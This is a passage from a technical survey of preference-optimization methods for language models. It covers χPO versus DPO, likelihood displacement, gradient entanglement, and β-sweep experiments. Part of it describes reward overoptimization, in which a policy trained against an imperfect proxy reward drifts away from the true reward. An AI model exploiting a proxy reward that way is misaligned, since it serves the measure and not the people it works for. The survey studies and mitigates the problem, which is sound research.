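DPO's link function is log ρ. The new method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), therefore minimizes

L = −log σ(β · [φ(ρ⁺) − φ(ρ⁻)]),

where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. The version in the theorem also clips the argument of σ to between −2R and 2R, where rewards lie between 0 and R. Beyond the upper limit the loss stops improving, even when labels are unanimous.

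The extra ρ makes a large difference for responses that become much more likely. At the KL optimum, ρ can reach exp(R/β), but under the mixed penalty it cannot exceed 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. To get the second limit, we use the fact that the ratios average 1 over the reference model's outputs, so at least one response has ρ ≤ 1 and hence φ(ρ) ≤ 1. No other response's φ can exceed this one's by more than R/β, so φ is at most 1 + R/β for every response. The same limit applies to ρ because φ(ρ) ≥ ρ whenever ρ ≥ 1. Neither penalty does much to stop a response from becoming less likely, since both allow its probability to fall by a factor of roughly exp(R/β).

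In the three-response example with reference probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the optimal policy under the KL penalty at β = 0.1 is (0.983, 0.017, 0.0001). The mixed penalty gives about (0.73, 0.27, 0.002), so the policy still produces the second response about a quarter of the time.

### The guarantee as a trade-off in β

Let J(π) be a model's expected true reward, without any penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model π̂ that χPO produces satisfies

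J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ constant × (ε√C + βC + ε²/β)

for every comparison model π_c, where C is the coverage coefficient of π_c. The statistical error is

ε = V · e^(2R) · √(log(N/δ)/n),

for n comparisons and N models in the class that training searches. V is the largest difference in implicit reward between any two responses to a prompt, under any model in the class.

The term ε√C is the error from limited data. The term βC is the error from excessive caution, which grows with β. The remaining term, ε²/β, is the error from overoptimization and shrinks as β grows. For C = 4 and ε = 0.02, all three terms equal 0.04 at β = 0.01. Raising β to 0.1 increases the error from caution to 0.4, and lowering it to 0.001 increases the error from overoptimization to 0.4. The best β is ε/√C. With that choice, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to C, which makes this a single-policy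 guarantee.

### A problem that defeats every β

The paper's counterexample has one prompt and four responses. The reference model gives a safe response, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is a decoy with a reward of 0. The rest of the time, the model gives a bad response, also with a reward of 0. The learner is given the rewards, but not which of the two rare responses is the excellent one.

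With 100 comparisons, about 13% of datasets contain neither rare response. The two possible reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the proof assumes that the wrong one is chosen. No method can find the excellent response from such data, but a good method should still do about as well as always giving the safe response. The following table gives the optimal probabilities under the wrong reward function for n = 100. Lost reward is how much less reward a policy earns than it would by always giving the safe response.

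| β | DPO: safe | DPO: decoy | DPO: lost reward | χPO: safe | χPO: decoy | χPO: lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.50 | 95% | 5% | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.30 | 93% | 3% | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 0.08 | 78% | 2% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 62% | 1% | 0.19 | 56% | 1% | 0.22 |

At β = 0.1, DPO also produces likelihood displacement. The probability of the safe response falls from 50% to 40% and that of the common bad one from 49% to 0.3%, so every response in the data loses probability to the unseen decoy. The advantage of χPO is that it can use a low β safely. At β = 0.2, it is more cautious than DPO and loses slightly more reward.

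In this one-prompt problem, DPO does work with a well-chosen β. At β = 1/log n, which is about 0.22 here, its loss is 0.08 and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The full proof rules out every β by adding a second prompt where the safe response is only slightly better than the others, so a model trained with a high β hardly learns to favor it. Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 6%, DPO's average loss over the two prompts is at least 1/16 when β is below 1/(2 log n) and at least log 2/(16 log n) when β is above that threshold.

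The bound for high β is small, about 0.009 for 100 comparisons and 0.003 for a million. The claim that no β works is therefore about how quickly performance improves with data. Starting from a thousand comparisons, halving a loss proportional to 1/√n takes four times as many comparisons, while halving one proportional to 1/log n takes a thousand times as many.

### An SFT term as a form of pessimism

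In 2024, Liu et al. and Cen et al. proposed making DPO pessimistic by adding an SFT term, and proved single-policy guarantees for it. Huang et al. reconstruct the argument as a game. The learner chooses a model, and an opponent then chooses a reward function that fits the data well but scores the model as low as possible relative to the reference. The best model in this game still scores well under the least favorable plausible reward.

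This game is hard to solve when the policy is a language model, so the derivation reverses the order of play. The opponent commits to a reward function first, and the learner responds with the known optimum of the KL-penalized objective. The solution minimizes the DPO loss plus a multiple of −E[log π(y)], with y drawn from the reference model. The added term is an SFT loss and, apart from a constant, a forward-KL penalty.

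Reversing the order leaves the solution unchanged if the set of possible reward functions is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Networks of a fixed architecture generally do not form a convex set. The set in the counterexample is not convex either, because it contains only two reward functions. The two corresponding models have the same average log-probability on the reference model's text, so adding an SFT term of any weight does not break the tie between them. DPO with an SFT term can therefore fail just as DPO does.

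If the set also contained the average of the two reward functions, both rare responses would have a reward of 0.5 under that average. The SFT term would favor the corresponding model, which gives the safe response 97% of the time at n = 100 and β = 0.1. The failure therefore depends on the set containing only the two extremes. Huang and colleagues conclude that an SFT term is not enough to mitigate overoptimization, but their proof shows only that the guarantee can fail without convexity. A large network can represent far more than two reward functions, and the theory does not determine how often such ties occur in practice.

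### The assumptions behind χPO

χPO's guarantee has demanding assumptions of its own. The class of models must contain the exact optimum under the mixed penalty, a condition called realizability. The implicit rewards must also differ by at most V for every pair of responses, including responses that are not in the data.

Much of χPO's protection comes from this bound, because the χPO loss, like the DPO loss, has no term for unseen responses and so has the same null-space problem. If V = 1 and β = 0.1, no model in the class can make any response more than 11 times as likely as under the reference, so a one-in-a-million response can rise to at most 11 in a million. Huang and colleagues argue that the bound does not make the problem trivial, because the optimum under the mixed penalty obeys such a limit anyway. The KL optimum can require ratios near exp(R/β), so a class that contains it cannot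 have a comparably tight limit.

They write that developers can measure V and control it by clipping. However, they concede in an appendix that enforcing the bound on the models themselves may be impractical, because it requires checking all pairs of responses. A second algorithm in the paper avoids V by training a separate reward model with bounded outputs and then applying a smoothed χ² penalty during RLHF, but this gives up DPO's main convenience, which is not needing a separate reward model.

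The best β also depends on the comparison model's coverage, which nobody knows in advance. Huang and colleagues prove that in some settings one β is best for all comparison models, but they have no way to find it from data. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n avoids the need to know the coverage, but the loss then grows with C rather than √C, a tenfold difference when C = 100. The factor e^(2R) in the statistical error is 7.4 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5. Huang and colleagues call this exponential dependence on R intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

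The χPO paper also proves that single-policy guarantees are impossible for general preferences, which may be cyclic. For that case, it offers an iterative version of χPO that needs broader coverage. *SquareχPO*, a 2025 follow-up, extends the method to private and corrupted data.

Barla and colleagues object to the assumption that the reference model generated the data. Developers often train small models on responses from larger proprietary ones, whose probabilities they cannot obtain. The public UltraFeedback dataset, for example, includes responses from GPT-4. If the data came from another model, a small ratio π/π_ref does not show that the data cover a response well.

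### Tests on summarization

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and about 93,000 training examples. GPT-4o judged the summaries against those in the fine-tuning dataset. The table gives win rates, averaged over three runs.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
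| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference is within the margin of error. It widens with longer training and lower β, where overoptimization should be worse. χPO also kept the model closer to the reference in KL at the same β, but its win rate at β = 0.05 still fell by 8 percentage points between the second and fourth epochs.

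The researchers tuned χPO more than DPO, searching over variants of χPO's link function for each setting and describing no similar search for DPO. According to their appendix, only the run with β = 0.05 and two epochs used φ(ρ) = ρ + log ρ. The other five replaced ρ with its fourth root, which is easier to optimize, and four of those also reduced the weight on log ρ. The researchers say these modified links also have guarantees, but ones that improve more slowly as data grow. The experiment therefore supports a stronger penalty than KL, but it does not closely test the χ² theorem.

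In an independent comparison, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same task with both methods. The settings favored DPO, since the learning rate and β (0.01) came from common practice for DPO. After one, two and four epochs, DPO's win rate against the original model was 51.8%, 45.0% and 34.7%, while χPO's was 51.2%, 48.9% and 48.3%. χPO again lost much less with longer training, but neither method clearly improved on the original model. After one epoch, the two also scored almost the same on general benchmarks of instruction following and conversation.

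### Other divergences

KL and χ² belong to a family called f-divergences, which have the form Σ π_ref(y) · f(ρ) for some function f with f(1) = 0. Wang and colleagues had shown that many of them lead to a DPO-like loss in which f′(ρ), the derivative of f, replaces log ρ. Their work required f to be convex, but Pipano and colleagues prove that this isn't necessary. For a smooth f whose derivative has a limit at zero, the derivation works exactly when f′(ρ) goes to −∞ as ρ goes to zero. Plain χ² fails this condition because its derivative approaches −1.

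They also connect the choice of f to likelihood displacement. The loss is the same whether the penalty covers all responses or only those in the dataset. In the dataset-only version, if some unseen response has at least as high a reward as every response in the data, then each response in the data keeps at most a fraction c of its reference probability, where c is the value of ρ that minimizes f. This limit is 0.37 for KL and 0.57 for the mixed χ² penalty, so χPO should reduce displacement without preventing it.

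The SquaredPO loss uses f(ρ) = ½(log ρ)², which is smallest at ρ = 1. It is equivalent to DPO with β replaced by β/ρ for each response, so the regularization strength doubles for a response that has lost half its probability. Among preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.6% kept losing probability through the fourth under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. In a second test with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, the figures were 36% and 1.6%.

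SquaredPO's win rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0% throughout, which is stable but barely better than the original model. The loss may be too conservative. Its derivative, (log ρ)/ρ, peaks at ρ = e, so making a preferred response more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference increases the loss. The condition c ≥ 1 is also necessary but not sufficient for avoiding displacement. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO.

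*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) compared several divergences on dialogue data with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, including forward KL, Jensen-Shannon divergence and the α-divergences, which lie between the two directions of KL. It selected α = 0.1 for its win rate. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) describes another use of f-divergences, in which some losses estimate the divergence between preferred and rejected responses. Those losses use f to separate good responses from bad ones rather than to penalize distance from the reference.

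### KL with pessimistic rewards

Other work keeps KL and makes the reward estimates pessimistic. Barla and colleagues divide the preference data into separate subsets and train a small set of added weights on each, using a modified DPO loss that makes the learned reward gaps more conservative. When generating text, they score each response by the lowest rescaled probability that any of the resulting models gives it, so a response scores high only if it does under every model. Their method, PEPO, has a single-policy guarantee without assuming that the reference model generated the data. The proof covers only finite sets of prompts and responses with a separate parameter for each. In experiments on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, PEPO improved on DPO. Exact sampling from the combined model takes longer when the individual models assign more different probabilities.

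The guarantees also depend on how models are compared. Huang and colleagues use true reward alone, while Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, use the penalized objective, which is reward minus the KL penalty. Under that objective, KL with pessimistic reward estimates achieves a single-policy guarantee, and the data needed to come within a gap g of the optimum grows as 1/g instead of the 1/g² required for true reward. Reducing the gap tenfold then takes 10 times as much data rather than 100 times. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes single-policy coverage as both necessary and sufficient for this problem. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026)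 proves the same 1/g rate for a forward-KL penalty, also using pessimism.

Zhao and colleagues find that penalties with a strongly convex f, such as χ², need neither pessimism nor coverage to reach this rate. The curvature of KL's function, ρ · log ρ, is 1/ρ, which approaches zero as a response becomes much more likely under the trained model than under the reference, while the curvature of χ² is 1 at every ratio. But the objective in these results includes the penalty, weighted by β. When β is high, the optimum is close to the reference model, so a trained model can nearly reach the optimum and still earn little more true reward than the model it started from.

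## Theory of training: why preferred responses lose probability

The guarantees above bound the quality of a finished model but do not describe how probabilities change during training. Preferred responses can lose probability long before a model nears any optimum. The gradient of the DPO loss determines how much β can limit this decline.

### One pair, one path

For a single preference pair, the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

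∇L = −β · σ(−βΔ) · ∇Δ, with ∇Δ = ∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻).

Neither β nor the reference model appears in ∇Δ, so, as noted earlier, they affect only the size of each step.

Theorists often study training in the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow. The parameters then follow a continuous path, and multiplying the gradient by a positive factor changes only how fast they move along it. Two DPO runs that start from the same reference model and train on the same single pair pass through the same models in the same order, even if one uses β = 0.1 and the other β = 1. When each reaches a margin of 5 nats, both models assign the same probability to any given response. IPO also follows this path until it reaches its target margin.

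β does affect how far along the path a run gets. DPO's push never quite reaches zero, but it falls to 1% of its initial strength at a margin of 5.3/β nats, which is 5.3 nats at β = 1 and 53 nats at β = 0.1. A run with few steps may end well before that. If the preferred response loses probability from the start, a higher β can therefore limit the loss but cannot turn it into a gain. If its probability first rises and then falls, as in Fisch and colleagues' bag-of-words model, a high β may leave the model near the peak.

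### Many pairs and adaptive optimizers

The gradient over many pairs is an average in which a pair with margin Δ has weight βσ(−βΔ). All margins are zero at the start, so the weights are equal and the first full-dataset step has the same direction at every β. Later the weights diverge. If one pair has reached a margin of 10 nats while another is still at zero, the first has 54% of the second's weight at β = 0.1 but only 0.009% at β = 1. A high β therefore concentrates training on pairs the model does not yet separate, while a very low β weights all pairs almost equally.

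This reweighting can change whether a preferred response gains or loses probability. Suppose that, per unit of σ(−βΔ), a pair's own term raises the log-probability of its preferred response by 1, and another pair's term lowers that same log-probability by 0.3. With the margins above, the net effect is positive at β = 0.1 (0.27 − 0.15) and negative at β = 1 (0.00005 − 0.15). The higher β causes the displacement in this example, but other margins and gradients can produce the opposite result, so no general rule connects β to the direction of change.

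Most developers use adaptive optimizers such as Adam or RMSProp, which divide each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant then makes almost no difference, so the tenfold difference in initial gradient size between β = 1 and β = 0.1 largely disappears. If the gradient shrinks slowly compared with the averaging window, the division also cancels much of the shrinkage. Training can then continue past the margin at which plain gradient descent would have practically stopped, until the gradient is as small as the constant that the optimizer adds to avoid dividing by zero. The optimizer rescales only the combined gradient of the preference pairs, so their relative weights remain. β therefore affects training less by slowing it and more by reweighting the pairs. Gradient clipping, batch noise and the learning-rate schedule affect how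 closely a real run follows this pattern.

### Gradient entanglement

The direction of the path depends on how the two responses' gradients overlap, as Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) show in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of log π(y⁺) and log π(y⁻). After one small step with learning rate η,

change in log π(y⁺) ≈ ηβσ(−βΔ) · (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻),

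change in log π(y⁻) ≈ ηβσ(−βΔ) · (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²).

The dot product g⁺·g⁻ is large when parameter changes that raise the probability of one response also raise that of the other. The paper calls this coupling gradient entanglement. The preferred response loses probability whenever g⁺·g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖². β does not affect this condition because it appears only in the common factor.

For example, if ‖g⁺‖² = 1, ‖g⁻‖² = 4 and g⁺·g⁻ = 1.5, the preferred response's log-probability falls by 0.5 nats for every 2.5 nats the rejected one's falls, or 0.25 nats per nat of margin gained. If the gradients kept these proportions, the preferred response would have lost 1.3 nats at β = 1 and 13 nats at β = 0.1 by the time the push fell to 1% of its initial value. When the preferred response has the larger gradient, both responses can gain probability, which is a problem if the rejected one is unsafe. Yuan and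 colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, and both responses tended to lose probability in their summarization runs with DPO.

Shared tokens are one source of overlap. Suppose the preferred response is "positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "negative sentiment", and the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.8 after "negative". Raising a token's log-probability pushes up its logit, the score from which the model computes its probability, in proportion to one minus that probability, so the preferred response contributes +0.1 and the rejected one −0.2. If the two contexts share parameters, the net push is −0.1, and "sentiment" becomes less likely in both. Yuan and colleagues prove a general version for pairs that differ in one token, assuming that the model gives the later, shared tokens at least as high a probability after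 the preferred token as after the rejected one.

The theory was tested by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the whole response was one word, such as "Positive", the correct label gained probability. When the preferred response was "Positive sentiment", it lost probability, and when it was "Positive sentiment based on my judgement", it lost more.

### Hidden states and unembeddings

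Yuan and colleagues prove that the preferred response gains probability when responses are a single token long, but their proof assumes that training changes only the model's last layer. Razin and colleagues show that this guarantee can fail when training also changes the rest of the network.

A language model converts the preceding text into a vector h, the hidden state. It also has a vector W_z, the unembedding, for every token z in its vocabulary, and the token's logit is the dot product W_z·h. The theory treats h and the unembeddings as free parameters and ignores how the network computes h. For one prompt and two single-token responses, gradient flow gives

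d log π(y⁺)/dt = βσ(−βΔ) · [(W⁺ − W̄)·(W⁺ − W⁻) + (1 − π(y⁺) + π(y⁻)) · ‖h‖²],

where W⁺ and W⁻ are the unembeddings of the two responses and W̄ is the average unembedding, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The last term comes from training the unembeddings and is never negative. The first comes from moving the hidden state, and it can be negative.

Training moves the hidden state h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, the preferred token's unembedding minus the dispreferred token's. This raises the logit of every token whose unembedding has a positive component in that direction. Suppose "No" is preferred over "Never", and "No", "Never" and "Yes" have unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Then W⁺ − W⁻ is (0, −1), and moving h one unit along it changes the three logits by 0, −1 and +1. If the tokens' probabilities are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, their log-probabilities change at rates of −0.2, −1.2 and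 +0.8. "No" loses probability because the subtraction cancels the component it shares with "Never", leaving a direction that favors "Yes". In Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along "No" and 3.14 perpendicular to it.

To test this in isolation, the researchers used prompts that ask whether the model would say a given statement. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, and repeated this with up to ten prompts per pair. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, and the largest average gains from the start of DPO to step 100. Many tokens differ only in capitalization or a leading space.

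| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall | Largest gain by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | "Yes" with a space, +0.60 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a space, +0.44 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | "Yes", +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "No", +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" with a space, +0.69 |
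| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Sure", +0.86 |

These falls are measured from a peak to a later low. In four of the six cases, including OLMo-1B's "Yes", the preferred token still ended above its starting probability. Those four cases do not meet the paper's definition of displacement, which compares the start of training with the end. Shifts to an opposite meaning could also be brief. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained 0.40 in probability after five steps, but by step 25 a lowercase "no" had gained 0.90. The most dramatic fall, Llama-3-8B's from 0.99 to 0.03, was mostly a change of spelling.

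Every DPO run used β = 0.1, and different learning rates gave similar results. For IPO, the researchers used a coefficient of 0.01, which sets a target margin of 50 nats. Lower coefficients gave similar results, while higher ones left the log-probabilities almost unchanged, as expected if the coefficient limits how far training goes. All runs used RMSProp, so they are not an exact test of the gradient-flow prediction.

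### The CHES score

In longer responses, the change in log π(y⁺) also depends on dot products between the hidden states at different positions. Each product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that more than 69% of these coefficients were positive on average, and they simplified the theory by setting all of them to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

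CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²,

where H⁺ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of y⁺, and H⁻ is the same sum for y⁻. A higher score predicts more displacement. The formula has the same form as the entanglement condition, g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁺‖², with summed hidden states in place of gradients.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two public datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest score to the highest, and trained a separate model on each subset. For UltraFeedback, the order of the subsets by score exactly matched their order by severity of displacement, for every model tested. Training on the lowest-scoring subset raised the probability of preferred responses, while training on the highest-scoring subset lowered it a great deal. Two other measures, edit distance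 and the similarity of the final hidden states, did not predict displacement.

This success may be partly due to response length. Over 99% of the hidden-state dot products in Llama-3-8B were positive, so the score tends to be high when the rejected response is longer. If all hidden states were the same unit vector, a pair with 100 preferred and 150 rejected tokens would score 100 · 150 − 100² = 5,000, and swapping the lengths would give −7,500. The researchers later used a length-normalized score to filter data, but they did not include the difference in length as a baseline in the ranking test.

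The theory also covers interactions between prompts with single-token responses. Another prompt's pair can lower a preferred token's probability if that token is its rejected response. An unrelated pair can too if, at the current prompt, the model assigns a higher probability to that pair's preferred token than to its rejected one. The size of the effect depends on how similar the prompts' hidden states are and on the other pair's weight, βσ(−βΔ), so β can alter the path of training.

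### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland's 2024 paper on learning dynamics starts with the push against the rejected response. It breaks the effect of a training step into three factors, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates: how logits affect probabilities, how similarly the network treats two inputs, and the gradient of the loss. β appears only in the gradient.

Lowering a response's probability raises the logits of all other responses in proportion to their current probabilities. The following example has four single-token responses whose logits can change freely. The last two columns give each log-probability's rate of change.

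| Response | Probability | Only lowering the rejected response | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.70 | +0.17 | −0.19 |
| Preferred | 0.20 | −0.33 | +0.81 |
| Other | 0.09 | −0.44 | −0.19 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −1.52 | −1.19 |

When training only lowers the probability of a rejected response that is already unlikely, the squeezing effect occurs: the most likely response gains probability and all the others lose it, including the preferred one. If the rejected response were the most likely one, all the others would gain probability.

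Ren and Sutherland suggested that squeezing causes likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues object that with single-token responses and a fixed hidden state, which the original analysis assumed, DPO's push toward the preferred response always outweighs the squeeze, as in the last column. Their proof does not rule out squeezing in longer responses, where the two responses' tokens follow different text, so the pushes need not cancel.

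Measurements on a small language model are consistent with squeezing. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on dialogue data. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.9 and of rejected ones by 26.4, and raised that of the model's most likely outputs by 5.9. When they weakened the push against rejected responses that were already improbable, the log-probability of preferred responses rose by 1.2, at a margin of 8.5. With IPO, it fell by 1.0 at the same margin. These results suggest that limiting the margin reduces displacement, while changing the balance between the push toward preferred responses and the push against rejected ones can reverse it.

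### Unequal pushes

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) give a related explanation in *3D-Properties*. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and find that the derivative for the rejected response is π(y⁺)/π(y⁻) times as large as the derivative for the preferred one. When β is below 1 and the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit, while the derivative for the preferred response approaches zero. They conclude that DPO eventually only suppresses rejected responses.

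This imbalance depends on the choice of variable. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives of the loss are equal and opposite, −βσ(−βΔ) and +βσ(−βΔ). A tiny probability changes very little in absolute terms when the parameters change, which cancels the growth in the loss's derivative with respect to that probability. Any difference in the responses' effects on the parameters must therefore come from g⁺ and g⁻, as in gradient entanglement.

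In a toy network with four prompts and ten responses, preferred responses first gained probability and then lost it to responses outside the data. The loss was mildest when both responses in each pair started out likely. In real training, pairs that the model generates itself come closest to this condition. On a math test, a 13-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model earned the top score on 32% of its answers before preference training, 37% after training on such pairs, and 27% after training on pairs in which both responses came from elsewhere. For a 33-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 44% to 47% with either kind of pair. The source of the responses also affects their quality, so these scores do not isolate the effect of starting probability.

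Yan and colleagues also give the two responses separate coefficients, β⁺ and β⁻. The preferred response then gains probability as long as g⁺·g⁻ is below (β⁺/β⁻) · ‖g⁺‖². In the earlier example, setting β⁻ to less than two thirds of β⁺ would make the preferred response gain probability instead of losing it, which no single β can do. But a lower β⁻ also weakens the push against rejected responses. In a poetry task with β⁺ = 0.1, lowering β⁻ below about 0.08 no longer consistently improved performance. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this push may help DPO generalize better than supervised fine-tuning.

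In all these accounts, displacement occurs because training against the rejected response also affects other responses. The accounts differ on which pairs cause the most displacement. In those based on entanglement and the CHES score, it is pairs with similar internal representations, whereas in the squeezing account and *3D-Properties*, it is pairs whose rejected response is already unlikely. A pair can have both properties, so both explanations may apply at once.

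### Benign and catastrophic displacement

As Rafailov and colleagues argued in 2024, preferred responses tend to lose probability if the reference model already imitates them. Suppose the preferred response to a prompt is A half the time and B the other half, and the reference model matches these proportions. If training moves the model to 90% A and 10% B, the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls by 0.51 nats, even if A is the better answer.

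Prior imitation training cannot be the only reason preferred responses lose probability. Razin and colleagues repeated their single-prompt experiments on base models without the fine-tuning stage, and the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B still fell from 0.94 to 0.10. The result is compatible with the claim that falling likelihoods can accompany improvement. Displacement can easily be benign when an open-ended question has many equally good responses, but almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics, where few responses are correct.

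Preferred responses can lose about the same amount of log-probability whether the model's behavior improves or worsens. When Razin and colleagues trained models to refuse unsafe requests, the preferred responses of Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 48 nats on average, and the model refused less often. Those of Gemma-2B-IT, trained on data filtered by CHES score, lost 46 nats, but that model refused more often.

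## Experiments that vary β in language models

In theory, β affects both the optimum and the course of training, but the theory does not predict the value at which a real model starts to get worse. Researchers look for that value with sweeps, in which they train the same model on the same data at several values of β and compare the results. The first such experiments predate DPO and varied the KL penalty in RLHF.

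### A law for reward-model training

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines what happens when a language model trains against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. Then they trained a language model to raise a proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

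Write d for the square root of the reverse KL between the trained model and its starting point. Relative to the starting model, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. (The paper writes the second constant as β, but it has nothing to do with the regularization coefficient.) The slope of R is a − b − b · log d, so the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = exp(a/b). The second distance is e times the first, which means about 7.4 times the KL. If quality peaks at 10 nats, the formula implies that the whole improvement is gone by 74 nats.

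Gao and colleagues also varied the coefficient of the KL penalty. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same whatever the coefficient. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run earlier would. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to other training settings, and they ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without a KL penalty.

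They also found that KL is a poor measure for comparing different training methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. It reached gold scores similar to those of reinforcement learning at a much lower KL.

### The same curve without a reward model

In the 2024 sweep described earlier, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO, IPO and SLiC follow the same law when the win rate replaces the gold score. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each run lasted one epoch on about 92,000 preference pairs, with four intermediate checkpoints. They measured the win rate on 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points when the rate is near 50%, so overall trends are more reliable than small differences between runs.

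Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased for all three losses. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d did about as well, so the data support the rise and fall more strongly than this particular formula. A smaller experiment with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and dialogue data gave similar results for DPO and SLiC.

Lower values of β led to a higher KL divergence at the end of training. Under weak regularization, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate after 25% of the epoch. Over the rest of the epoch, the win rate fell while the KL divergence kept rising. A length penalty changed the win-rate curve but did not remove the decline.

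IPO ended at a lower KL than DPO for the same β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no overoptimization. Part of this difference follows from the definition of β, because the same value does not regularize both methods equally strongly. In the paper, IPO's loss is (βΔ − 1)², which is minimized when the margin Δ reaches 1/β, or 10 nats at β = 0.1. At that margin, the gradient of DPO's loss with respect to Δ is still 54% of its initial size.

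The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and began to overoptimize almost immediately. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL. The results probably differ because Gao and colleagues enlarged the language model but kept the reward model fixed. In DPO the language model also supplies the implicit reward, so a larger network may improve both the policy and the reward.

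The accuracy of the implicit reward did not predict quality. IPO showed a weak positive relationship between the two, but only because larger models were better at both tasks. The relationship disappeared among IPO models of the same size.

Rafailov and colleagues also ran their toy experiment on paths through a tree at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Paths outside the data gained substantial probability at all three values, which is consistent with the null-space argument.

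### The best β and the drop below it

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, looked for the best β in chat models, starting from two fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, based on Llama 2. They trained each for up to three epochs on 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The score in the following table is the percentage of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with GPT-4's answers that the model won, adjusted for length. Ranking accuracy is the percentage of unseen pairs in which the model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one.

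| β | Mistral: score | Mistral: ranking accuracy | Tulu 2: score | Tulu 2: ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 43.5% | 8.5 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5% | 9.4 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 51.3% | 10.0 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4% | 10.5 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5% | 7.9 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

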